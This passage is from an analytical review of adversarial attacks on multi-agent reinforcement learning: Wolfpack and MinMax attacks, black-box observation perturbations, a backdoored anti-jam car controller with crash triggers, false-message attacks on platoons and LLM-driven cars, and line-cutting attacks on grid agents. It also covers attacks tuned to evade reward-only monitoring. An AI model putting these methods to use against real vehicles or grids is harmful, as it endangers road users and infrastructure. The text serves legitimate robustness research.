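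In a simulated battle of ten units against eleven, one manipulated unit's behaviour split its team into two groups, though the attacker didn't falsify any readings in the other nine units. The units that arrived first met the whole enemy force and died, and the enemy then turned on the rest. The team also fired at scattered targets instead of concentrating on one.

Part of that loss occurs simply because a team of ten has one fewer fighter once a member changes sides. The other attacks that Li and colleagues tested had the same advantage, but their own attack did the most damage in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the tasks were StarCraft battles, and the other six involved robots whose joints have separate controllers.

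Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small real robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One robot was the attacker and tried to keep the robots apart. Over ten runs per method, it did so significantly better than any rival attack. In the final positions, it had drawn only one of its nine victims away from the group, but under the other attacks all the victims gathered as usual.

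### Teammates who compensate

The main counter-argument is that a team has spare capacity, so its unaffected members can often make up for one that misbehaves, as they did when the robots gathered anyway. Lee and colleagues observe that StarCraft units heal a teammate under attack or move to guard it. If researchers train a team against attacks on single agents, the others learn to do this reliably.

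Lee and colleagues' Wolfpack attack therefore targets the helpers. The attacker first replaces one randomly chosen unit's action with the one that has the lowest joint value $Q^{tot}$. It then calculates how one more learning update, made in response to the damage, would change each teammate's individual values. The teammates whose preferences would change most are the likely helpers, and the attacker replaces their actions too for the next three steps. To choose when to start, it uses a model trained on past battles to predict how far $Q^{tot}$ would fall if the attack began at each of the next 20 steps. It favours the steps with the largest predicted fall.

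The researchers compared this with random attacks and with a set of learned attackers that each hit one unit at a time. The table shows the average percentage of battles won on six StarCraft maps. All the teams use QMIX to combine their agents' individual values.

| How the team trained | No attack | Random attack | Single-unit attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
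| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Against single-unit attackers | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

A team that had never trained under attack still won about 70 per cent of battles on average against attackers that targeted a single unit, so compensation by teammates works to some extent. It won fewer than 40 per cent when the attacker also hit the teammates who were helping. Win rates varied widely between maps. Under the Wolfpack attack, the same kind of team won 84.4 per cent of battles on one map with three units and 11.4 per cent on a map with eight.

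Wolfpack also hits more units than the attacks in the other columns, so its greater effect could come from the number of victims rather than from targeting helpers. Lee and colleagues tested this on two maps by choosing the later victims in other ways. Hitting the units nearest to the first victim did less damage than hitting the predicted helpers, and so did choosing both the units and the moments at random. The choice of victims therefore matters as well as their number. But because Wolfpack manipulates several units, the 39.4 per cent doesn't measure what a single manipulated agent can do.

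WALL, Lee and colleagues' training method, exposes the team to Wolfpack attacks during training. In one recorded battle, the units the attacker left alone moved back to protect the others, and the team won. Teams trained with WALL also did better against other attacks, both random and single-unit, than teams trained on those attacks.

### Attackers who know very little

A Wolfpack attacker needs the team's value function and control over its actions. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked whether an attacker with much less access could still disrupt a team. Many black-box attackers imitate a policy, which requires recording both the agents' observations and their actions. Andam and colleagues' first attacker can read and alter observations but never sees an action.

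It relies on the fact that cooperating agents need a consistent view of their surroundings. Two robots that have to intercept a moving target together will fail if each perceives it in a different place. The attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's, which is possible because the agents are looking at the same world. It then searches for the perturbations that make these predictions as wrong as possible:

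$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\right\|^2,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $o_{-i}$ is what the others observe. PGD finds it without any information about the victims' policies. The network normally trained on 5,000 steps of observations, but as few as 1,000 could be enough.

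The second attacker can't read the observations either and can only add errors to them. Random errors might push two agents the same way, which would leave their views fairly consistent. Andam and colleagues instead add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each altered reading so that any two agents receive the same sign on half of these readings and opposite signs on the other half. With four readings, one agent might get $(+,+,+,+)$ and another $(+,-,+,-)$. Three or more agents can't all have exactly opposite patterns, though such patterns would seem more disruptive.

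Andam and colleagues tested these attacks on 22 tasks, including StarCraft battles, warehouse robots that fetch shelves, and a game in which some food can be collected only if every agent acts at once. In several tasks, the observation-only attack matched or beat attacks that imitate the policy. It normally perturbs the whole team, although it can be limited to a few agents, so the results are better evidence that teams depend on a shared view than that one agent can disable a team. They also assume that the attacker can alter the observations, which may be the hardest part on real equipment.

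### Causing danger without hurting performance

All these attacks try to make the team fail at its task, which an operator would probably notice. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) looked for attacks that make a team more dangerous while it appears to work normally. They distinguish these from attacks such as SAJA (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025), which alters observations and actions together to reduce the team's reward.

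Their victims are agents trained to keep a safety cost, a running count of violations, separate from the reward:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^i(\pi)\le c^i\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

$J_R$ is the team's expected discounted reward, $J_C^i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted safety cost, and $c^i$ is the limit on that cost. This limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than Malik's condition for power lines, which must hold at every step.

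Reward and safety cost can rise together, because agents trained this way often give up some reward to stay safe. For example, a car that leaves less room around other vehicles arrives sooner. If an attacker pushes it into this riskier behaviour, someone who monitors only journey times will see an improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also formalise the idea of compensating teammates as Cooperative Resistance. Suppose the team is exactly at its safety limit, the cost varies smoothly with the agents' actions, and the benign agents have some influence over it. If the compromised agents push the expected cost up slightly, some small change in the benign agents' actions will push it down by the same amount. For example, if one car moves half a metre closer, its neighbour can move half a metre away.

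This proves that a suitable response exists, but the benign agents may not make it. Their policies are frozen, and they can react only to what they observe, usually a step later. Zhu and colleagues report two findings as evidence that the agents do react. The agents' actions change more from step to step when the safety cost is high, and the researchers' model of the response predicts the direction of these changes better than a version without it. Larger changes could also reflect confusion, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

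The attack, called MinMax, assumes that teammates will resist. It begins by choosing target actions for the compromised agents:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal M}^\star=\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal M}}\ \min_{\nu_{\mathcal U}}\ Q\left(s,\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal M},\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal U}+\nu_{\mathcal U}\right)$$

$\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal M}$ stands for the actions of the compromised agents, $\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal U}$ for the normal actions of the benign agents, and $\nu_{\mathcal U}$ for the benign agents' response, which is limited in size. $Q$ is the victims' estimate of future safety cost. The attacker looks for actions that remain harmful even after the benign agents' most helpful response, then uses PGD to find perturbations, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that bring the compromised agents' behaviour as close as possible to those actions. The attack is white-box because it requires the policies, the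 cost estimates and the full state of the environment.

### Two cars that drift

MinMax chooses the compromised agents' actions jointly, so it can find combinations that cause harm even when each action alone would not. Suppose two cars in adjacent lanes will collide if the distance between them shrinks by 6 metres. They won't collide if only one drifts 4 metres towards the other, but they will if both do, because their combined drift is 8 metres.

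Zhu and colleagues measure such joint effects by subtracting the separate effects from the combined one:

$$\Delta_{\text{coupling}}=\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\Delta_i$$

If a crash counts as 1, a 4-metre drift by either car alone has an effect of 0, but both drifts together have an effect of 1. The joint effect therefore exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 1. An attacker or safety engineer who tested these drifts one car at a time would conclude that they were harmless. Separate tests can also overstate a team's vulnerability to a joint attack. If each car could drift 7 metres, either could cause the crash alone, but both together would still cause only one, so the joint effect minus the separate effects would be 1 − 2 = −1.

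Here too, an uncompromised agent can counteract the attack. If only one car is compromised and drifts 7 metres towards the other, the second car can prevent the crash by moving 2 metres away, because the gap then shrinks by only 5 metres. If both are compromised, no uncompromised car is left to move away.

### The measured effect

In the main experiment, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands that turn objects around. A violation occurs whenever one particular finger moves outside its permitted range. Zhu and colleagues chose the compromised agents at random and allowed each reading to change by up to 0.06. The table gives the average safety cost per run for teams trained with four safe learning methods.

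| Training method | No attack | One compromised agent | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

The average reward was slightly above normal in all twelve attacks. Another version of MinMax chooses target actions by predicted reward instead of predicted cost. With three compromised agents, it raised MACPO's reward from 526.3 to 567.2 while nearly doubling its safety cost. A monitor that flagged only drops in reward would have missed all of these attacks.

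The evidence that MinMax succeeds because it models the teammates is weaker. Simpler attacks that increase the predicted cost or reward, without considering how the teammates will respond, did almost as well. In 7 of Zhu and colleagues' 24 comparisons with these attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for MinMax's extra safety cost includes zero. Against MACPO with three compromised agents, even random noise produced a cost of 128.8, almost the same as MinMax's 129.8. However, the noise also reduced the reward to 497.4, so an operator would have been more likely to notice it. Against MAPPO-Lag, random noise caused no violations.

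The study's one driving task is a simulated junction without traffic lights where six automated cars have to avoid each other. The safety cost depends on how soon nearby cars would collide at their current speeds. Choosing target actions first, as MinMax does, raised this cost more than the simpler attacks did. The attacks compromised only one car, so the test can't show whether two manipulated cars are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

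### A limit on the damage

Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the safety cost that an attack can add. For an attack on a single step, it is

$$\tilde V_c(s)-V_c(s)\le 2m^2\varepsilon L_{\max}c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$V_c(s)$ is the expected future safety cost from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_c(s)$ is the expected cost under attack. $m$ is the number of compromised agents. $L_{\max}$ limits how quickly a policy's action probabilities can change as its observations change, and $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits how much one agent's action can affect the safety cost. $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability, across all combinations of actions, of moving directly from $s$ to an unsafe state.

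The number of compromised agents enters the calculation twice. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change one agent's action probabilities by at most $L_{\max}\varepsilon$, so $m$ agents can change the team's by at most $mL_{\max}\varepsilon$. Changing the actions of $m$ agents can also affect the cost up to $m$ times as much as changing one agent's. Multiplying these effects gives a bound proportional to $m^2\varepsilon$. Three compromised agents therefore raise the bound to nine times its value for one, while tripling the perturbation only triples it. For an attack that lasts a whole run, the bound has a further term that grows with $m^3\varepsilon^2$, because the team gradually reaches states it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

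An upper bound rules out greater damage, but it doesn't show that any attack can do that much. This one can be extremely loose. With one compromised agent, $\varepsilon=0.06$, $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of at most 1 per step, and, for illustration, $L_{\max}=c_{\text{ind}}=1$, the formula for a whole run allows more than 15,000 in added cost, although the discounted total can never exceed 100. Zhu and colleagues' lower bounds don't guarantee any damage. The bound for a single step is the same expression with a minus sign, so it allows for an attack that makes the team safer. The bound for a whole run shows only that the total cost can't be negative.

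The measured costs grow more slowly than the square of the number of compromised agents. MinMax added about 40 to MACPO's cost with one compromised agent, 60 with two and 64 with three. Growth with the square would have made the last two figures about 162 and 364. For WCMASAC, the added cost was about 6, 12 and 19, which is close to proportional. The experiments do support a weaker claim, that the number of compromised agents generally matters more than the size of the perturbation. With a simulated running robot, compromising more agents generally increased the cost more than raising $\varepsilon$ did, and in the robot-hand task a larger $\varepsilon$ sometimes made the attack less effective.

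### Is cooperation itself the weakness?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can help an attacker, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. Their experiments don't test this, because they didn't compare their victims with agents trained without safety limits or with agents that ignore each other. All four of their training methods produce cooperating agents with safety limits. On this task, at least, the choice of training method mattered more than the attack, since MAPPO-Lag had a lower safety cost with three compromised agents than MACPO had with none.

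Across the seven training methods that Lee and colleagues compared, teams that performed better without an attack did not tend to suffer more under one. This is some evidence against the idea that cooperation makes teams fragile. Teams trained with RARL won 92.5 per cent of battles normally and 52.5 per cent under the Wolfpack attack, while those trained with ERNIE won 99.1 and 50.5 per cent. WALL had the best results in both conditions, even though it deliberately encourages units to help each other. Normal win rates were above 92 per cent for every method, so the comparison provides little evidence about teams that cooperate badly.

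The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that teams are vulnerable when they depend on particular teammates behaving as they did in training, and become more robust when they have practised covering for one another. The earlier merging experiment is consistent with this, since joint training reduced collisions only if the car in the target lane behaved optimally.

### From games to cars and grids

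In one respect, the damage is probably worse in StarCraft than it would be on the road. The enemy takes advantage of every lapse, and dead units don't come back, so a few bad moves can decide a battle. Other road users mostly try to avoid a collision, and human drivers often leave more room when they see an automated car hesitate. They can also adapt to odd behaviour in ways that a frozen policy can't.

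In other respects, games may understate the damage one manipulated agent can do to a team. Cars and power lines affect their neighbours physically. A car that brakes forces the one behind to brake, and a switching action in one region changes the flow of power in the next, so an error can spread even among agents that were trained separately. Other agents also need time and space to compensate. At 25 metres per second, a car that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds travels 5 metres between decisions.

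The attacker also has to work fast enough. MinMax took about 0.6 seconds to calculate each step's perturbations in the robot-hand task. That would be too slow for the merging cars, which make decisions five or ten times a second, although a faster implementation or a precomputed attack might solve this. The delay would hardly matter on a grid with five-minute steps.

None of these four studies tested a power grid, and an L2RPN agent that controls a whole network has no teammates to mislead. The findings apply more naturally to grids with divided control, such as a group of inverters that each adjust the voltage in their own area. Each inverter also influences the voltages that the others respond to, so a false reading at one could make several correct in turn and set off an oscillation. Andam and colleagues' observation-only attacker needs strongly related readings, which neighbouring points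 on a grid provide. However, a grid operator could use the same relationship to detect false readings.

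## What have attacks on driving agents shown?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted video games and simulated robots. The driving experiments cover a single car whose readings an attacker can alter, a car whose driving agent has a backdoor, lines of cars that follow each other by radio, and traffic lights that rely on reports from vehicles.

### A few false readings in a left turn

A driver turning left at a junction without traffic lights has to judge gaps in the crossing traffic, and for a few seconds a wrong decision can cause a crash. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used this manoeuvre to test how few false readings an attacker needs. Each agent drove one car in SUMO, a traffic simulator. It observed the car's speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of up to six vehicles around it. It chose only how hard to accelerate or brake. Its reward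 at each step was the car's speed as a fraction of the maximum, 15 metres per second, minus 1 if the car crashed. An episode lasted at most 30 steps.

The attacker is a learned agent too. At each step it decides whether to interfere and, if so, which acceleration it wants the car to choose. FGSM or PGD then calculates a perturbation that pushes the policy towards that acceleration. The car perceives

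$$s_t'=s_t+x_t\delta_t,\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_t x_t\le\Gamma$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the attacker interferes at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of attacked steps per episode. The attacker earns a reward only for collisions. Fan and colleagues rejected the simpler option of reversing the car's own reward, because an attacker trained that way might just slow the car down.

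The table shows the percentage of 100 test episodes that ended in a collision when FGSM generated the perturbations, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, and FNI-RL is a method designed for safe driving.

| Victim's training method | No attack | Learned timing | Every step | Random target actions | Action replaced outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
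| PPO | 10 | 96 (2.5) | 98 (17.4) | 46 (25.8) | 100 (1.6) |
| SAC | 0 | 88 (2.7) | 94 (20.1) | 47 (24.6) | 100 (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20 | 94 (2.0) | 100 (17.4) | 76 (22.2) | 94 (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2 | 94 (2.8) | 100 (16.7) | 49 (23.9) | 94 (2.8) |

Two or three well-timed false readings caused almost as many crashes as false readings at every step. Earlier attackers on Pong used a hand-made rule to choose when to act, whereas this attacker learned its timing. FNI-RL's safety training gave little protection. Its cars crashed in 2 per cent of normal episodes and 94 per cent of attacked ones.

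In the last column, the attacker overrides the car's acceleration directly instead of altering its readings. False readings were nearly as effective, which reflects badly on the policies. But the results also reflect how dangerous the junction is, since a few wrong accelerations in crossing traffic would probably crash a car whatever program was driving it. The weakness specific to a learned policy is how easily small false readings produce those accelerations. Fan and colleagues didn't attack a classical driving program, so their results can't show whether one would be harder to mislead.

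The timed attacks caused collisions more often in heavier traffic (88 to 98 per cent of episodes) than in lighter traffic (64 to 84 per cent). Even overriding the acceleration caused collisions in no more than 84 per cent of episodes in light traffic, presumably because there was often nothing to hit.

There are two reasons for caution. First, some of the victims drove poorly even without an attack. The TD3 car crashed in a fifth of its normal episodes, and the PPO car crashed in almost a third of its own in light traffic. Each had trained for only 12,000 steps, a tiny fraction of the training that Gleave and colleagues' victims received. Second, it is unclear how much the attacker knows. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker has access only to the agent's observations and actions, but they don't explain whose gradients they used for FGSM and PGD. If they used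 the victim's gradients, the attack is white-box.

The follow-up study *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) largely answers the objection about poor drivers, because its victims crashed in at most 2 per cent of normal episodes. It also added a second task, merging from an on-ramp. The attacker is openly white-box, since it calculates perturbations from the victim's policy. It could attack at most four steps per episode, with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

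Such a tight limit makes the attacker hard to train, because it rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a network to imitate successful attacks by earlier attackers, and penalised the new attacker for departing from it. The penalty shrinks as the new attacker improves, because the imitating network isn't very good. When used alone, that network caused cars trained with PPO to crash in 51 per cent of left turns and 16 per cent of merges.

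The finished attacker caused collisions in 64 to 81 per cent of left turns and 56 to 82.5 per cent of merges, depending on the victim's learning algorithm. Against TD3, the guidance raised the collision rate from 39 to 80.5 per cent in left turns but lowered it from 65.5 to 56 per cent in merges. Even without guidance, the attacks caused collisions in at least 39 per cent of episodes on average, so the victims' weakness doesn't depend on this training method.

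Fan and colleagues don't convert the budget of 0.05 into metres or metres per second, so it's hard to judge whether another sensor on the same car would expose the false readings.

Learned adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one in front, is also vulnerable. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, introduces an attack that makes a hazardous situation look safe, so the agent drives overconfidently and performs significantly worse.

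An attack on a driving agent can do harm without causing a crash. An extended-range electric vehicle has a battery and a small engine that can recharge it on the road, and a learned controller can decide how much to use each. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) significantly degraded the performance of such a controller in a delivery vehicle by perturbing its inputs, which are not images. Such an attack would more likely waste fuel or drain the battery than injure anyone, and the driver might never notice it.

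### A backdoor in a car that prevents jams

These attackers have to alter a car's readings while it is driving, but an attacker who has already planted a backdoor can trigger it just by driving nearby. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a car meant to prevent traffic jams.

Traffic jams can form without an accident or a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues in which drivers on a circular track all tried to hold the same speed. Small deviations grew into stop-and-go waves that travelled around the circle. When the car ahead slows, a person reacts late and brakes harder to compensate, which passes a larger disturbance to the next driver. Stern and colleagues later removed such waves on a real track by controlling one automated car with simple classical methods. Other researchers then trained policies to do the same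 in simulation.

Wang and colleagues recreated the circle in SUMO, with 21 vehicles on a single-lane track 230 metres long. A learned controller drove one car, and a classical car-following model simulated the human drivers. The learned controller observed only its own car and the one in front. Its reward rose as all the vehicles came closer to the desired speed and as their speeds fluctuated less. The researchers switched the controller on after 100 seconds, once waves had formed. About 50 seconds later, the traffic was moving at a nearly uniform 3.8 metres per second, with gaps of about 5 metres.

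The trigger is a particular combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. A malicious driver in front can produce it by slowing down at the right moment.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker records 80,000 normal observations together with the clean controller's actions. The attacker then adds 800 trigger observations, pairs them with harmful actions, and retrains the controller on the mixture. The trigger has to be physically possible, and it shouldn't stand out from the normal data. Wang and colleagues checked this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset, allowing for how much the data normally vary:

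$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}$$

Here $x$ is the trigger expressed as speeds and spacings, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the normal observations, and $\Sigma$ describes how their values vary and move together. The trigger for restoring a jam had a distance of about 15.5 and the trigger for causing a crash had a distance of 8.8, both well within the cutoff of 27 that contains 99 per cent of normal observations.

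The first attack was meant to bring the jam back. At 155 seconds, the malicious driver slowed to 3.64 metres per second while the automated car was doing 3.99, with 13.45 metres between them. The clean controller would have accelerated gently, but the one with the backdoor braked at 2.1 metres per second squared, then sped up again five seconds later when a second trigger appeared. By about 180 seconds, the waves had returned and some vehicles were stopping completely. Because such waves travel backwards through the traffic, away from the malicious driver, the jam would be hard to trace to its cause.

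The second attack makes the automated car hit the one in front. Wang and colleagues call it an insurance attack because many countries hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision. The trigger is centred on a speed of 4.02 metres per second for the automated car, 1.99 for the car in front, and a gap of 2.36 metres. The harmful action is an acceleration of 0.66 metres per second squared. In one second, the automated car travels about 4.35 metres, which equals the gap plus the distance the car in front covers in that time.

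In the recorded run, the automated car accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared and crashed one second after the trigger appeared. The clean controller braked at 2.98 metres per second squared and avoided the collision. The researchers repeated the attack from 20 random starting conditions, and it caused a crash every time. The figures imply an impact at only about 9 kilometres per hour, but both cars stopped and blocked the entire track.

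On a two-lane track, where the automated car changes lanes rapidly to smooth traffic in both, the attack again caused a crash. One lane came to a halt and stop-and-go waves formed in the other.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal this backdoor. Without the trigger, the altered controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. Two methods for detecting backdoors, which look for unusual patterns in the data or in the network's internal activity, also failed to separate the trigger samples from normal ones.

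The attacker first needs a lot of access, including the controller's normal data and the chance to retrain the controller before the customer receives it. Once the targeted car is on the road, the attacker only needs to drive another car fairly precisely. Wang and colleagues compared the altered controller with a clean learned one, but didn't attack a classical controller. Someone with the same access could also write a harmful rule into a classical program. An engineer reading the code would have a reasonable chance of finding that rule, whereas retraining a network only changes its numbers slightly.

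### Platoons that depend on radio

The car in Wang and colleagues' experiment reacts only to the vehicle in front of it. Cars in a platoon, a closely spaced line, also act on radio messages. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses these messages to keep much shorter gaps than would be safe with sensors alone. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers a 5-metre gap in 0.18 seconds, so it needs to receive the signal that the car ahead is braking almost as soon as the braking starts.

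van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, attacked three platoon controllers in simulation. All three are classical, with equations that engineers wrote down instead of a learned policy. One keeps a constant distance, using messages from the platoon's leader and from the car in front. The second estimates the acceleration of the car in front when messages stop arriving. The third uses the position, speed and acceleration of every car in the platoon, and also responds to the cars behind.

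The platoon had eight cars, and the attacker controlled one of the followers. As a legitimate member of the platoon, that car has valid cryptographic keys, so digital signatures don't stop its false messages. The car reports a fixed false speed or acceleration, or a position that drifts further from the truth with each message. The attacker doesn't need to know the controller's parameters or calculate gradients to do this. In a separate attack, jamming blocks the messages altogether. The researchers left out attacks by the lead car, because whoever drives it controls the platoon anyway.

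The controllers differed significantly in their resilience, but van der Heijden and colleagues found that jamming or false data could disrupt every one of them effectively and easily. The test is a deliberately severe one. Some of the false reports would be easy to catch, such as a speed of 150 metres per second or braking at three times the acceleration of gravity. The simulated jamming also blocks every message, which a real jammer might not manage. In earlier work by Alipour-Fanid and colleagues, a drone that jammed only some messages still left radio-linked cars better off than cars without radio. The radio-linked cars stayed stable 1.7 seconds apart, while the others needed 2.2 seconds. (Stability here means string stability, in which disturbances shrink as they pass down the line.)

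An attacker can also disrupt classical controllers without sending any messages. According to van der Heijden and colleagues, Dadras and colleagues showed that one car can make a platoon unstable just by how it drives, even when the others rely only on their own sensors. This resembles the adversarial policies that Gleave and colleagues trained, except that the victims are classical controllers. *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) describes a motorway simulator in which a learned agent practises driving irrationally around vehicles that use classical models for cruise control and lane changes.

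In some work on vehicle spacing, the learned component defends against the attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018) modelled a contest between an attacker who manipulates a car's data and a car that learns to keep its distance despite the manipulation. In *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, Vyas and Dey (2025) trained an extra control input that kept a simulated platoon of electric vehicles from colliding under attack. Neither result shows how a platoon would fare if an attacker targeted the learned policy.

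### Cars that exchange sentences

Platoon messages consist of a few numbers, but some newer systems let cars describe the road to each other in ordinary language, for example to warn that a pedestrian is about to cross. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked these ordinary-language messages.

In this experiment, a multimodal language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interprets each car's surroundings, writes its messages and chooses its actions. Unlike the others, these cars were not trained to drive with reinforcement learning, so the results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning policies, but they show what can happen when cars rely on each other's reports.

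Gao and colleagues ran 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four communicating cars in each. The attacker can interfere with the cars' messages but not with their sensors or software. It can block, delay, repeat or rewrite messages, for instance by reporting clear weather instead of fog or leaving out a nearby vehicle. It can also invent cars and send messages in their names. The driving score in the table combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

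| Condition | Driving score (%) | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no attack | 55.94 | 72.07 | 0.51 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.71 | 1.04 |
| Messages blocked | 39.60 | 58.02 | 1.49 |
| Messages delayed or repeated | 42.30 | 58.08 | 0.58 |
| Messages rewritten | 30.31 | 42.63 | 0.55 |
| Messages rewritten, invented cars added | 35.13 | 49.32 | 0.72 |

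Rewritten messages lowered the driving score the most, from 55.94 to 30.31 per cent, which is below the score of cars that didn't communicate. Most of the loss seems to come from unfinished routes, since the figure for vehicle collisions barely rose.

When messages were blocked rather than rewritten, the driving score stayed above that of cars driving without cooperation, but vehicle collisions nearly tripled to 1.49, exceeding the 1.04 recorded without cooperation. This may be because the cars had come to depend on reports that sometimes failed to arrive. An operator who looked only at the overall score would rank blocking as less serious than rewriting, even though it led to far more collisions between vehicles.

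The score was five points higher with invented cars added than without them, although they should have made the false messages more convincing. With only 32 scenarios, that difference could be partly chance. Even without an attack, the driving agents completed only 72 per cent of their routes, so they were far from competent.

Gao and colleagues also built a filter that checks each message for suspicious content, compares it with what the receiving car perceives, and looks for contradictions between senders. It raised the score under rewritten messages to 51.27 per cent. But the checks took about a second with GPT-4.1, longer than the 20 to 500 milliseconds the researchers give as the real-time requirement. They didn't test the attacks or the filter on cars with classical controllers.

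### Drivers who mislead traffic lights

Learned traffic signal controllers choose which direction gets a green light based on detected traffic, and some of this data may come from the vehicles themselves. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) describes a group of vehicles that falsify their reports to shorten their own journeys. Another learned agent coordinates the false reports to save the group as much time as possible.

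Sending false data worked better when the vehicles coordinated it than when each vehicle sent whatever suited it best. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined the group, perhaps because colluders arriving from different directions compete for the same green light. The attackers only need to be able to send the traffic signal false data, and don't need access to its hardware. Drivers who want to get home sooner have an ordinary motive for this attack, while it is harder to see who would gain from making a stranger's car crash in a left turn.

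The findings concern learned traffic signals, and the paper calls for tests on more types of them. A classical signal that gives more green time to longer reported queues would presumably also respond to fake queues.

### The missing comparison with classical controllers

These experiments show that learned driving agents are vulnerable to attack. None applied the same attack to a classical controller doing the same job, so they do not show that learning causes the vulnerability.

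Whether a learned policy is more vulnerable than a classical program may depend on the type of attack. Suppose a classical program turns left only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 60 metres away. An attacker who can inflate distances by up to 5 per cent could make it accept a gap of about 57 metres, but no shorter, which is probably harmless. A learned policy's error has no known limit unless someone works one out, because a small change in its readings might turn braking into acceleration at almost any distance. But if the attacker can erase the oncoming car from the readings, the classical program will turn in front of it just as readily as a learned policy would.

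The driving studies are consistent with this distinction. Small perturbations caused the crashes in both Fan studies, where the attacked controllers were learned. Wholly false or missing messages disrupted classical platoons without exploiting a neural network. Settling the matter would require testing both kinds of controller at the same junction, with the same false readings and similar accident rates before the attack.

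The simulations also leave out much of a real car. The cars in the left-turn and stop-and-go experiments received positions and speeds directly, whereas a real car has to work these out from cameras, radar and other sensors. If it combines several sensors and averages their readings over time, a false value that lasts a single step might have little effect. But extra sensors and software also give an attacker more places to interfere. The Fan attacks assume the attacker is already inside this system and don't measure how hard it would be to get in.

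The largest gap is that these studies did not test cars that had learned to drive together, even though the merging systems built by Chen and colleagues and by Ibork and colleagues train cars this way. The left-turn, merging and stop-and-go experiments each had only one learned car, surrounded by vehicles that followed fixed models. The studies in which false information passed between cars used classical platoons or language models. The idea that one manipulated car could mislead a jointly trained team still rests mainly on experiments with games and simulated robots.

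## What have attacks on power grid agents shown?

Some attacks on grid agents falsify the agent's readings, as in the driving experiments, while others disconnect power lines. Results from line disconnections are harder to interpret, because losing a line would strain any operator, human or automatic. Grid research has also compared how learned and conventional controllers handle false readings on the same task, which the driving studies have not done.

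### An opponent that cuts lines

Pan and colleagues attacked agents that had done well in the L2RPN competitions. Their attacker is a second learned agent, whose reward is the negative of the grid agent's. It observes the state of the grid and can disconnect one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours of simulated time. It does not tamper with the grid agent's readings or software, so it is an adversarial policy like the one Gleave and colleagues trained. It can target only about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues also excluded any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

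The main tests used part of a standard test grid, with 36 substations and 59 lines, and lasted at most 864 five-minute steps, or three days. One victim, the KAIST agent, had won a 2020 L2RPN competition that had no opponent. The other, the PARL agent, was Baidu's winning entry in the later competition that year. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout. The columns come from different simulated environments, so only figures within a column are comparable.

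| Lines cut | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| At random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| At random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| By the learned attacker | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Under the learned attack, the KAIST agent kept the larger grid running for just under three hours and the PARL agent for 35 minutes. In most runs, a single cut caused the blackout.

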